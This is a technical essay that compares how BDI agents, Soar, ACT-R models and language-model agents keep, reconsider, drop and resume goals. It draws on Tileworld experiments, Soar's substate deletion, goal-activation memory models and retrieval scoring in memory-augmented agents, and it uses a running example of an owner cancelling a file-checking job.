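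When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective at low rates of change (dynamism), but the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent lost the most effectiveness, because it made a new plan after every move and so spent four time steps planning for each step it moved.

The bold agent's lead at low rates of change is harder to explain when planning takes no time, because the cautious agent doesn't lose time by replanning. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it is natural to stick to a plan in a world that is unlikely to change. The cautious agent may have kept abandoning holes it had nearly reached whenever a closer one appeared.

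In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack ran a larger experiment in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent had more to deliberate about because it had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.

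The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. Its advantage was largest at intermediate rates and was not statistically significant at the slowest or the fastest. In the slowest world, the agents usually had enough time to deliberate, and their scores varied widely. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack's explanation for the peak is that as the world speeds up, an agent gains more by deliberating less but loses more when it misses an opportunity.

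Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents overtook committed ones when the world changed quickly enough, but Pollack did not. Her committed agent used a filter with an override, so it could still respond to important changes, and deliberation was more demanding in her version of the Tileworld. The rates of change in the two sets of experiments may not be comparable, so it isn't clear whether a cautious agent would have overtaken a committed one in a world that changed faster than any she tested.

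The experiments suggest that BDI agents don't inherently hold their goals firmly. The researchers could make an agent more or less committed by changing a setting, and the best setting depended on how quickly the world changed and how long planning took.

They also tested a limited kind of commitment. An agent that switched to another hole was still trying to score points, and nobody told it to stop. The results therefore concern how often an agent should reconsider the means to its goal, and provide little evidence about when it should abandon a job someone has given it.

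The file job has a similar trade-off in how often the agent looks for messages. Suppose it looks only after every 25th file, and the owner cancels the job after file 60. The agent will find out at file 75, having checked 15 files for nothing. If it looks after every file, it checks no unwanted files but has to look up to 100 times. When looking takes a fraction of a second and checking a file takes several minutes, looking after every file is clearly better.

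### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

A fixed setting is a problem if the designer doesn't know how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an agent that decides when to reconsider. Their method comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as an action with its own value. This value is the expected improvement in the agent's next action, minus the loss caused by the delay. If the value is positive, the agent deliberates. Otherwise, it carries out the next step of its current plan.

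Calculating the value exactly could take longer than deliberating, so the Tileworld agent uses a rough estimate. It deliberates when

```
distance to the current hole > average distance / estimated number of new holes
```

The average distance is the mean distance from the agent to every square on the grid. The agent uses the normal rate at which holes appear to estimate how many new ones have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose it is six steps from its current hole and the average distance is ten. If it estimates that one new hole has appeared, the right-hand side is ten and it keeps going. If it estimates two, the right-hand side is five and it stops to deliberate.

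When planning took no time, this adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its advantage over the bold agent shrank. When planning took four time steps, the two were about equally effective, although the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it still outperformed the bold agent, but that is true only if making fewer moves is better, which the effectiveness score doesn't take into account.

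The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer, although one might expect it to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, which makes it worth planning again sooner. The Tileworld rule has no term for the time spent planning, though the general theory does, so an agent that took this time into account might behave differently.

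The experiment also gave the agent the true rate at which holes appeared, and that rate never changed. In a new environment, an agent would have to learn the rate or rely on a designer's guess. Schut and Wooldridge planned to have later agents learn it.

In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues used information about how well a plan was working to decide when an agent should reconsider its intention. Their simulated robot, Milou, had to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B in a factory and take them to a laboratory. A BDI program chose where to go next, while a separate navigation program planned the route and steered the robot. The navigation program continually sent the BDI program two numbers between 0 and 1, which measured how far the robot had achieved its current intention and how suitable its present route was. A rise in the first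 or a drop in the second could make the BDI program reconsider.

Milou set off for room A. After about 20 seconds, it found the main door closed, and the suitability of its route fell to 0. The navigation program found another way in through a cluttered corridor, but rated this route only 0.2. The BDI program reconsidered and sent Milou to room B first.

When Milou returned to room A, the door was still closed. The suitability score fell again, and the BDI program reconsidered again. It had changed its plan the first time, but now it had no other room left to visit, so it kept the intention and Milou took the difficult corridor.

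Parsons and colleagues report only one simulated run and don't compare Milou with a robot that used another policy. The run shows that the two programs can work together, but not that their method is better than reconsidering at fixed intervals. Both numbers measure progress towards the current destination, so neither would have changed if the people in the laboratory had stopped wanting the crisps. Milou would have needed another trigger to make it stop.

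Cariani argues for returning to IRMA's override. An agent that reconsiders at fixed intervals responds to the passage of time, when it should respond to changes in the world or in its own desires. Comparing how desirable two options are overall would avoid this problem, but this may take almost as much work as deliberating.

Cariani also criticizes the rule based on average distance and new holes, which reappears in later work by Schut and colleagues, because other properties of a hole, such as its value, should also affect whether reconsidering is worthwhile. Leaving out value did no harm in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment because every hole was worth 10 points, but the rule would need to change in a world where values differed. He also doubts that using the rule should be called reasoning about reasoning, since the agent only runs a simple test on its surroundings.

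His own proposal is to compare options on individual factors that the agent can assess at little or no cost. In the Tileworld, these might be the number of points a hole is worth and its distance from the agent. Each factor *i* has its own threshold, τᵢ, and the agent reconsiders if a new option is sufficiently better on at least one of them:

```
dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ
```

A nearby hole worth few points or a valuable hole further away could trigger reconsideration. The agent would then deliberate properly about whether to switch. Pollack and Ringuette's points rule is a special case in which the agent considers only points.

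Cariani's agent compares a new option only with an existing intention that answers the same question. For example, when the question is which hole to fill, the agent compares a new hole with the one it already intends to fill. If the agent has no intention that answers a question, the override doesn't apply, and the agent takes up the question when it becomes relevant to its plans.

For the file job, factors the agent can assess quickly could include who sent a message and whether the sender marked it as urgent. These would let the agent respond to a short cancellation from the owner without studying every incoming message. They might not help if the owner put the cancellation in the last paragraph of a long, ordinary-looking email. Cariani accepts that factors the agent can't assess quickly will not trigger the override, because assessing them would use up the time that the agent's intentions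 are supposed to save.

The designer still has to choose the factors and set a threshold for each one. Cariani describes how the rule would work in a small Tileworld example, but he leaves the comparison with other policies to future simulations.

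## How Soar creates, drops and resumes subgoals

A BDI agent keeps an intention until a rule removes it, whatever its commitment strategy, but Soar keeps a subgoal only while the facts it depends on hold. When those facts change, Soar deletes the subgoal and any unfinished work on it, even if the agent was one step from completing it.

### The decision cycle

A Soar agent acts by selecting and applying operators, one at a time. The Soar manual divides each cycle into five phases:

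```
input:        add new data from the sensors to working memory
proposal:     fire rules that interpret the situation, propose operators
              and compare them
decision:     select one operator, or create a substate
application:  fire rules that carry out the selected operator
output:       send commands to the outside world
```

The manual's main example is a program for the blocks world. Three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and the agent has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. In the proposal phase, one rule marks a block as clear if nothing is on top of it, and another proposes moving a clear block. Each block can go on top of either of the other two, so Soar starts with six proposed operators. When a rule fires, its result may cause other rules to match or stop matching, so Soar continues the phase until nothing more changes.

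Rules compare operators by creating preferences. A preference can describe one operator, for example as acceptable, best, rejected or required, or it can rank one operator above another. The decision procedure first looks for a required operator, then discards any that are prohibited or rejected, then discards any that rank below another candidate, and finally checks which are marked best or worst. If several operators are left and the rules have marked them as equally good, Soar picks one at random.

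In the application phase, rules make the selected operator's changes. If the agent moves A onto B, the rules remove the fact that A is on the table and add the fact that A is on B. Soar keeps checking the preferences during this phase. If it would now select a different operator, it immediately deselects the current one and chooses a replacement in the next decision phase.

### Impasses and substates

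At an impasse, Soar creates a substate, a temporary working area for resolving it.

| Impasse | What has gone wrong | How a substate can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The preferences don't separate two or more operators | Compare the operators and add preferences |
| Conflict | Operator A is better than B, and B is better than A | Require one operator or rule out the others |
| Constraint failure | Two operators are required, or one is both required and prohibited | Remove the reasons for the conflicting preferences |
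| State no-change | No acceptable operator is available | Propose one |
| Operator no-change | Soar has selected an operator but can't apply or finish it | Carry it out in smaller steps |

A tie occurs in Soar's *Planning and Learning* tutorial, where the agent has a three-gallon jug and a five-gallon jug and must get exactly one gallon into the smaller one. With both jugs empty, it can fill either, and it has no rule for choosing between them. The substate lists the two tied operators. For each one, the agent copies the current situation, tries the operator on the copy and evaluates the outcome. It turns the evaluations into preferences, and as soon as these determine a single choice, Soar selects that operator and deletes the substate. Trying an operator may lead to another tie, which creates another substate below the first.

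An impasse can also be a planned part of the work. In an example from Laird, a robot has an operator for moving a block but no rule that carries it out directly, so selecting the operator causes an operator no-change impasse. In the substate, rules propose picking the block up and putting it down, and each of these leads to a further substate with operators for moving and opening the gripper. Soar breaks the task down according to which rules match at the time, without a stored list of steps. The same type of impasse arises when a robot has started a long movement and only needs to wait.

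Every substate links to the state above it, called its superstate. The chain begins with the top state, which lasts for the whole run. Soar's stack therefore has the oldest state at the top and the newest at the bottom, the reverse of the goal stacks described earlier. An AgentSpeak interpreter runs only the top plan of an intention, but in Soar, rules can fire at every level of the stack on every cycle, starting with the oldest.

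The stack can become deep. Wray and Laird (2011), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, describe TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft. It has more than 450 subtasks and sometimes works on over ten levels of them at once. For example, a pilot may be turning to a heading to get close to an enemy aircraft, as part of an attack that is itself part of an intercept.

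The purpose of a substate is to produce a result, which is anything created there that is linked to a higher state. In the jug example, the result is a preference for filling one of the jugs. Once Soar can select a new operator at the level where the impasse arose, it deletes the substate and everything below it but keeps the results.

Soar also deletes a substate if events make it irrelevant. In the manual's example, an agent is deciding whether to move block A or block B when a child throws A out of a window. The agent no longer has a choice to make, so the substate disappears without having produced anything. Subgoals also disappear when the agent achieves them, so someone watching the stack couldn't tell from the disappearance alone whether the agent had achieved the subgoal.

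When a substate produces a result, Soar can learn a new rule from it, which is called chunking. Soar traces the result back through the rules that led to it and finds the facts in higher states that those rules relied on. These facts become the new rule's conditions and the result becomes its action, with variables so that the rule also covers similar situations. The next time such a situation comes up, the new rule fires and the impasse doesn't occur, so the agent may need only one step where it previously needed a stack of subgoals.

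### What lasts in working memory

When a rule makes an inference, or proposes or compares operators, its results have *i-support* (instantiation support), meaning that Soar removes them when the rule no longer matches. For example, once block A is on top of block B, Soar removes the inference that B is clear.

Rules that apply a selected operator give their changes *o-support*, or operator support. These changes stay until another operator removes them or Soar deletes the state that contains them. Some changes have to last after the conditions that allowed them stop being true. For example, the agent can move A onto B only if B is clear, but the move makes that condition false. If the result lasted only while B was clear, the move would undo itself.

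A lasting fact can become out of date, though. Wray and Laird give the example of a TacAir-Soar pilot who should attack offensively if friendly planes equal or outnumber enemy planes, and defensively otherwise. To choose, the pilot uses a substate to count the aircraft. The count needs o-support because each new number replaces the last. If the pilot counts more enemies than friends and one enemy then flees, the two sides may be equal, but the old count remains and the pilot keeps attacking defensively. Other friendly pilots may be relying on this pilot to attack offensively.

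A programmer could write a rule that removes the count whenever an aircraft leaves, but they'd have to anticipate every change at a higher level that could affect any lasting fact at a lower one. Wray and Laird found from TacAir-Soar that this took a lot of time, and that programmers still missed cases, which led to failures that were hard to reproduce.

The researchers preferred to make Soar itself responsible for removing facts affected by a change. One version recorded the reasons for each lasting fact separately, so that Soar could remove only the affected ones. They abandoned this version because, in a flight simulator, it at least doubled the time an agent needed, and memory use kept growing during long manoeuvres.

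Soar keeps one record for each substate, which the Soar manual calls the goal dependency set. When an operator creates a lasting fact within a substate, Soar finds the facts in higher states that the new fact depended on and adds them to the set. If any fact in the set changes, Soar deletes the whole substate. If the impasse still exists, Soar creates a new substate and the agent starts that part of the work again.

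This remedy can delete more than necessary. If one enemy plane flees, the pilot loses the whole count and has to start again, although most of the aircraft are still there. The pilot can also lose facts in that substate that are unrelated to the plane. Wray and Laird argue that a well-designed subtask should contain few unrelated facts, so most of what Soar deletes would have needed deleting anyway.

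### What automatic deletion costs

Wray and Laird compared the new version of Soar with the previous one, which deleted a substate only if the facts that had led to it changed. They tested both on building a three-block tower from each of 981 starting arrangements. They also used a smaller version of TacAir-Soar, in which a lead pilot and a wing pilot flew a patrol lasting ten simulated minutes. They measured about 50 patrol runs per pilot for each version of Soar.

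| | Previous version | With automatic deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks: rules in the program | 188 | 175 |
| Blocks: average decisions per task | 87.1 | 141.1 |
| Blocks: average computing time | 413 ms | 392 ms |
| Patrol: rules in the program | 591 | 539 |
| Lead pilot: average computing time | 1,683 ms | 1,030 ms |
| Wing pilot: average computing time | 12,576 ms | 2,175 ms |

The new version needed fewer rules in both tasks. In the blocks task, it also made 62% more decisions, because it kept dropping subgoals and creating them again. For instance, the rule for stacking a block required an empty gripper, so it stopped matching as soon as the agent picked up the block, and the stacking subgoal disappeared.

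The programmers had to add 16 rules to deal with such cases, mostly about what to do while holding a block. Wray and Laird regard this as an improvement, since the previous agent couldn't solve any problem that began with a block in the gripper. Computing time still fell slightly because the new set of rules happened to be quicker to match, which Wray and Laird don't expect in general.

The wing pilot's large gain is explained more simply by the end of repeated commands than by automatic deletion. In the previous version, each subtask kept its own record of the commands it had sent to the aircraft, so two subtasks sometimes sent the same command. In the new version, the programmers had to move these records to the top state, where every subtask could read them, and the repetition stopped. They could presumably have done this in the previous version too, so the wing pilot's figures make automatic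 deletion look more efficient than it is. The lead pilot's smaller gain is probably a better measure of its effect.

The new version of the pilot was slower to launch missiles. It took 0.95 seconds on average after an enemy came within range, compared with 0.27 seconds for the old version. The programmers had split the launch into separate subtasks, and small changes in the aircraft's position kept interrupting the subtasks. Wray and Laird interpret the delay as more careful aiming and report that it didn't allow enemy planes to escape.

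Wray and Laird also suggest a way to protect a subtask from interruption, which they call a deliberate commitment. When the subtask starts, the agent copies the facts the subtask needs into the top state. The subtask then uses only these copies, so changes in the situation can't interrupt it. Another rule has to remove the copies afterwards. The programmer has to build this protection for each subtask that needs it.

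An interruption can also leave something unfinished in the outside world. Wray and Laird describe a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove before leaving. Soar deletes the cooking subgoal but doesn't turn off the stove. The agent needs a fact on the top state recording that the stove is on, and a rule that responds to that fact.

Wray and Laird mention in a footnote that a changed fact could instead prompt the agent to reconsider whether to continue with an intention. This would work much like the override in IRMA. In the version they tested, Soar deletes the substate without deliberating.

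### Counting to 100

Marinier, in *concurrent goals*, a page of advice for Soar programmers, uses an agent that has to count to 100 and also answer messages. In simplified form, its rules are:

```
on the top state:
    counting isn't complete  ->  propose count-to-100
    a message has arrived    ->  propose respond-to-message, marked best

in the substate for count-to-100:
    there is no count        ->  set the count to 0
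    there is a count         ->  add 1
    the count is 100         ->  record above that counting is complete
```

No rule carries out the operator `count-to-100` directly, so selecting it leads to an impasse, and the agent counts in the resulting substate. Suppose a message arrives when the count is 37. The operator for answering it is marked best, so Soar deselects `count-to-100` and deletes the substate, including the count.

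After the agent answers the message, counting still isn't complete, so the same rule proposes `count-to-100` again and Soar creates a new substate. The new substate contains no count, so the agent starts again from 0.

The agent still has its goal but no longer knows how far it had got. In the file job, it would recheck the first 36 files, whereas an AgentSpeak agent would continue with file 37.

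Starting again is acceptable if the job is short and interruptions are rare, but if messages arrive often enough, the agent may never reach 100. Marinier also points out that repeating a step may do harm outside the program. For example, if the agent reports each number to another system, that system will receive the early numbers twice.

The solution is to keep the count on the top state and give each new substate a link to it:

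| | Count kept in the substate | Count kept on the top state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 37 | 37 |
| While the agent answers | Deleted | 37 |
| When counting begins again | 0 | 37 |

Soar still deletes the substate when the message arrives. But the count already exists when Soar creates the new substate, so the rule that sets it to 0 doesn't fire and the agent continues to 38.

In the file job, checking a file takes several steps. If the top state records only that the agent is on file 37, the agent will return to the right file but may try to open it again. The programmer must either save enough of the agent's progress to prevent this or make sure that repeating a step does no harm.

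Soar's response to the cancellation after file 60 depends on the rule that proposes the job. If that rule tests only whether the job is complete, as in the counting example, the agent will keep checking files through file 100. If it also tests whether the owner still wants the files checked, the proposal disappears when the agent learns of the cancellation, and Soar deletes the substate. Unlike the `not cancelled` context in AgentSpeak, this test can take effect in the middle of a file.

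However, a cancelled job can leave its data behind. In Marinier's program, the last step of counting removes the count from the top state, so an agent that stops at file 60 never removes it. If the owner later asks for a new check of all the files, the agent may find the old count and begin at 61.

According to Marinier, Sam Wintermute tried to write general rules that would automatically save every substate's data on the top state. They mostly worked, but they identified the saved data by the name of the goal. If an agent was answering one radio message when a more important one arrived, it had two goals with the same name and no way to determine which data belonged to which goal. The rules also couldn't detect when a goal was finished and its data could be deleted.

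The stack records which subgoals the current situation justifies. This helps a Soar agent drop work that has become pointless, but makes the stack a poor place to store anything that has to outlast an interruption. For a long job, the programmer has to set up the agent to keep its progress somewhere else.

### Goals kept outside the stack

TacAir-Soar's programmers handled interruptions by putting them on the stack. If a radio message arrived while a pilot was flying to a waypoint, the program added a subgoal for the message at the bottom of the stack. After answering, the pilot continued to the waypoint with its earlier subgoals still in place. But answering the message didn't help the pilot reach the waypoint, so the stack no longer showed which goal served which. The rules learned about messages through chunking could also include irrelevant details of the flight.

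The programmer can also write a joint goal. In Marinier's example, an agent has to walk and chew gum, so the programmer creates a single goal of walking while chewing gum, with its own rules for alternating between the two. Most programmers avoid this because each combination of goals needs a new joint goal.

Other programmers hardly use the stack. They keep a pool of goals on the top state. Each goal has its own data, and subgoals link to the goals they serve. NGS, a set of macros for Soar, provides one version of this pool. An operator can run whenever its goal is in the pool. In the counting example, the goal and its count stay in the pool while the agent answers the message, so nothing has to restart.

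If a goal in the pool has i-support, Soar removes it as soon as the reason for it no longer holds. Soar removes the counting goal this way when counting is complete. For the file job, the programmer could make the goal depend on the owner's request, as in Cohen and Levesque's relativized goals. The agent would then keep the goal and its place when the message arrives, and drop both when the job is cancelled.

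The pool has drawbacks similar to those of running several intentions in Jason. Soar usually chooses at random among the operators of all current goals, so the agent may continue counting before it has finished handling an urgent message. Work on one goal may also change data that another depends on. Programmers must add rules to make a sequence of steps run without interruption. Because the agent does all its work on the top state, chunking has no substates to learn from.

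Soar's long-term memories can also hold goals. Laird lists an agent's long-term goals among the contents of semantic memory, which stores general facts. Episodic memory saves a snapshot of the top state at the end of each decision. The snapshot doesn't include substates, so an agent that has lost its count can recover it from episodic memory only if the count was on the top state.

Agents have also used episodic memory for future tasks. An agent imagines the situation in which it should act, stores that situation in memory, and recalls it when a similar one occurs. For example, this could help an agent remember to send a report when it next sees the owner.

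### Goals that exist only in rules

In the eight-puzzle example, working memory described the goal, but it doesn't have to. In the manual's blocks-world program, no element of working memory describes the finished tower. A single rule stops the program when block A is on B and B is on C.

This agent's working memory contains the positions of the blocks and the proposed moves, but not the goal of those moves. The goal is only implicit in a rule that describes a tower. At the start, Soar chooses at random among six equally good moves, so the goal only determines when the agent stops.

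The counting program is similar. The operator's name, `count-to-100`, appears in working memory and gives a reader a good clue to the goal. But Soar attaches no meaning to names, and the number that ends the count is in a rule. If a programmer changed that number to 50 without renaming the operator, the agent would stop at 50 even though its goal was still named `count-to-100`.

The manual recommends neither form in all cases. With an explicit description, one general rule can compare the current situation with whatever goal the agent has, and other rules can use the goal to guide the choice of moves. But some goals are hard to describe as a structure in working memory, and for those a rule may be the only practical choice.

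### The psychological objection to goal stacks

Soar is also a theory of how people think, and some psychologists doubt that people store their goals in a stack. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) argues that early researchers adopted the stack as a simplification. They wanted to study how people break problems into parts, so they assumed that a person could always return to the right goal. Later writers treated this assumption as a finding about human memory.

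People forget goals that a perfect stack would keep. For example, they take their copies from a photocopier and leave the original inside. If a task doesn't force them to take up the most recent goal first, they take up goals in various orders.

Altmann and Trafton built their alternative in ACT-R, a system like Soar whose main purpose is to model human thinking. They switched off ACT-R's goal stack and stored goals in the same way as other memories. Each memory has a level of activation, and whichever goal is most active directs behaviour. They calculate activation as

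```
m = ln( n / √T )
```

Here *m* is the goal's activation, *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, *T* is the time since they formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm.

When someone first forms a goal, they retrieve it many times in quick succession, so the total number of retrievals, *n*, rises fast and activation goes up. Once they turn to the task itself, *n* hardly changes while the goal's age, *T*, keeps growing, so activation falls. If they never retrieve the goal again, activation drops by about 0.69 each time *T* quadruples. To keep it level over that period, they would have to double *n*.

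Old goals fade in the same way but don't vanish, so they compete with the current one. A person has to rehearse a new goal enough to make it stronger than its competitors. If they rehearse it too much, its remaining activation interferes with the next goal after it is finished. Activation also varies randomly from moment to moment, so an old goal can sometimes be more active than the current one by chance.

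A suspended goal is harder to recall than newer goals, which have been rehearsed more recently. To retrieve it, the person needs a cue, such as an object or a thought, that they connected with the goal before suspending it and that is present when they want to resume. Someone who hears the phone ring while checking file 37 has a moment to look at the file number before answering. Altmann and Trafton predict that this short interval matters a great deal for resuming the task.

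They tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks on peg A, the player must move disk 3 to B before moving disk 4, the largest, to C. That requires first moving disk 2 to C, which requires moving disk 1 to B. The player moves disk 1 immediately and has to remember the other moves. The goal for disk 3 becomes relevant again only after two moves, which take five to ten seconds.

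Altmann and Trafton used data from an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues. In the four-disk puzzle, players took 9.7 seconds on the first move, 6.6 on the ninth, 5.4 on the thirteenth, and between 2.0 and 3.1 on each of the others. In the model, players plan and rehearse a new set of goals during the long pauses. The model accounted for 99% of the variance in move times with four disks and 95% with five. When Altmann and Trafton prevented it from retrieving old goals, the figure for five disks fell to 52%.

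They then used the model, without further adjustment, to predict how many moves players would need:

| | Fewest possible | Model's average | Players' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four disks | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Five disks | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

A rival model with a goal stack, by Anderson and Lebiere, fitted the move times equally well but solved every puzzle in the fewest possible moves. The times therefore don't show whether people use a stack. The evidence against a stack comes from people's mistakes, and that comparison rests on two averages from a single puzzle. Altmann and Trafton's model predicts both averages well, but a stack model with an added source of random error might match them too. Altmann and Trafton reply that adding random error wouldn't easily explain why people forget certain goals, such as retrieving the original from a photocopier, more often than others.

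A defender of Soar can also say that an artificial agent doesn't need human weaknesses. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) attributes the difference between the two systems largely to their purposes. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, while Soar's has no size limit. Laird acknowledges that the lack of a limit makes Soar less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory, but it can also make complex agents easier to build. The owner of the hundred files would have no reason to want an agent that forgets file 37 as a person might.

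While the situation is stable, Soar's stack holds every subgoal in order and without error. Altmann and Trafton object to this perfect memory. But when an urgent message arrives, Soar may delete a subgoal completely, whereas a person would probably remember something of it. Altmann and Trafton think fading goals are useful because they stop people from persisting with one thing for too long. Soar avoids this problem by checking whether the reasons for a subgoal still hold.

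Their account may apply better to the long-term goals that Soar keeps in semantic memory. To retrieve one, an agent has to supply a cue, and Soar looks for the best match, favouring items that the agent has used often or recently or that are linked to the current contents of working memory. Soar took this method from ACT-R. If the cue is vague, the agent may retrieve a different goal that it has used more recently.

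## How a language agent works out its aim at each step

A Soar agent can keep a goal in working memory while it does something else, because working memory lasts from one decision to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, describes language models as stateless, meaning that they retain no information between calls. For a language agent to pursue one goal over many steps, the scaffold has to supply the goal, or text from which the model can infer it, at each step.

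### One step of the loop

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) divide a language agent into a model and a harness, which is their word for the scaffold. In simplified form, the harness runs this loop:

```
repeat:
    context := instructions + task + retrieved notes + recent history
    output  := a sample from the model, given the context
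    if the output is a thought:  add it to the history
    if the output is an action:  run it, add the action and its result
    if the output is an answer:  stop
```

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in much the same way. InfoQ (2026) reports that each turn begins with a prompt made up of general rules, a list of tools, and an input that includes details of the local environment and files such as AGENTS.md, where programmers leave instructions for agents. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the program then sends the prompt to the model, runs any tools the model calls, and repeats with the results.

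*ReAcTree* (2025) writes the choice of an action as

```
aₜ ~ p( · | P, g, cₜ )        where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, ..., aₜ₋₁, oₜ)
```

Here *P* is the initial prompt, which contains standing instructions and worked examples, *g* is the goal in ordinary language, and *cₜ* is the record of observations and actions so far. The sign ~ means that the program samples the action from all possible continuations, according to the probabilities the model gives them.

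The goal *g* appears on the right-hand side at every step, but the left-hand side contains only an action, so the model doesn't return an updated goal for the program to store. When file 37 is open, the model receives the instruction to check 100 files and a history ending with the contents of file 37, and the most probable next action is to inspect that file. The agent's aim at that moment is to finish file 37, although no variable stores that aim.

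| | Does it last between steps? | In the file job |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes | A general tendency to follow instructions |
| Pinned text, which the scaffold puts into every context | Yes | "Check all 100 files in order" |
| History and stored notes | Until the scaffold cuts or replaces them | "File 36 checked" |
| The current aim | No, the model works it out again | Finish inspecting file 37 |

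### Thoughts as temporary aims

The simplest way to carry an aim over to the next step is to have the model write it down. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let the model choose between acting and writing a thought. The scaffold adds each thought to the context, where it can influence later steps, but the thought has no effect on the outside world. A thought might divide the task into parts, record which part is finished, or name the next one. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) points out that the original ReAct loop just appends each new thought and observation to the existing text, so a designer can adjust only the user's request and the initial prompt.

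Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it in a drawer. They ran Google's PaLM-540B on 134 games with six versions of the prompt. With thoughts, the agent solved 71% of the games using the best prompt and 57% on average across the six. Without thoughts, it solved 45% using the best prompt, and it often failed to divide the goal into subgoals or lost track of the state of the house. In a third condition, thoughts could describe only the surroundings and what remained to be done. The agent then solved 53% using the best prompt and was often wrong about which subgoals it had finished.

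These figures don't show how much of the benefit came from reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that a thought in the prompts' worked examples typically comes straight after the task, repeats it, and adds guidance for that kind of problem. The examples also came from the same class of task as the game the agent was about to play, so removing the thoughts also removed some task-specific advice.

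A written thought strongly influences the next action. *ReflAct* (2025) compares agents with and without thoughts, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a thought in the context, the model concentrated its probability on fewer actions and depended much less on the rest of the history. When the researchers changed the thought, the probabilities also changed, for better or worse depending on the thought's quality.

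A thought can therefore serve partly as an intention. If the model has written "file 37 is still open, so I should inspect it", it is likely to inspect the file. But no code enforces the thought, and a mistaken thought influences the model just as much. Thoughts can also be too persistent. On a question-answering task, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct sometimes got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They suspected that this happened because their program always chose the most probable text.

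### Choosing which notes to put back

ReAct works as long as the whole history fits into the context. *Generative Agents* (2023) deals with a history that doesn't fit. It describes a simulated village of characters run by a version of ChatGPT, each with a "memory stream", a list in ordinary language of everything the character has perceived. Before the model chooses an action, the scaffold retrieves the memories with the highest scores:

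```
score = recency + importance + relevance
```

The formula has a weight for each term, but the researchers set all three to 1. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10, giving cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how similar in meaning the memory is to a query, which is usually about the current situation. A model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the scaffold measures the angle between the two vectors.

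Suppose the agent with the hundred files used this system. Its note about the job is 100 hours old, and nothing has retrieved it since, so its recency is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. An urgent message now asks why a printer has stopped working. The agent has a fresh note about the printer, which has nothing to do with the files but closely matches the message. Dividing the importance ratings by ten gives:

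| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner wants all 100 files checked | 0.61 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.81 |
| The printer is out of toner | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If the context has room for only one note, the model will get the toner note and not the goal note. The goal note scores lower partly because of its age and partly because the query is about a printer. If the scaffold had retrieved it a moment earlier, its recency would be 1.0 and its total 2.2, which would only tie it with the toner note. A query such as "What work have I not finished?" would raise the goal note's score.

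*Generative Agents* also rescales each term before adding, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If these were the only two notes in the stream, the goal note would score 0 + 1 + 0 and the printer note 1 + 0 + 1. Rescaling gives recency more weight in a short simulation. Over two days of game time, the unscaled recency of an untouched memory falls only to about 0.79, but after rescaling, the oldest and newest memories always differ by 1 in recency.

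Prompts for reacting to events also included a paragraph summarizing the villager's goals and disposition, so these goals didn't depend on this competition alone. Each villager also had a plan for the day, which the model first wrote in five to eight parts and then broke down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The scaffold stored the plan in the memory stream. At every time step, it prompted the model to decide whether the villager should continue with the plan or react to what had just happened. If the villager reacted, the model rewrote the rest of the plan.

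Without a stored plan, the model could make a character repeat what he had already done. When the researchers gave it the background of a student named Klaus and the time of day, and asked what he should do next, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. Each answer was sensible at that moment. With a stored plan, Klaus ate once and then went to the library.

Text could also preserve a goal for longer. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited customers at her café and decorated it the day before, and five characters came. This is a single episode, but it shows that an agent can pursue an aim over a day or more without a goal stack.

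According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the 2023 scoring scheme. Some newer systems change parts of it. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, matches memories by keyword and by place and time as well as by meaning, and still adds recency and importance.

In *Memory decay for long running agents*, the company Mem0 describes its own product, which multiplies relevance by a decay factor instead of adding the two. It also treats repeated retrieval as better evidence of a note's usefulness than its age, much as Altmann and Trafton's formula for human memory counts retrievals. Multiplication would put the goal note further behind, at about 0.18 (0.61 × 0.3) against 0.8 for the printer note. Nowledge's *Memory decay* describes another product, which sets a minimum decay score for important notes. This keeps an old goal from disappearing,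 but the ranking still depends mostly on meaning, so a query about a printer would still favour the note about toner.

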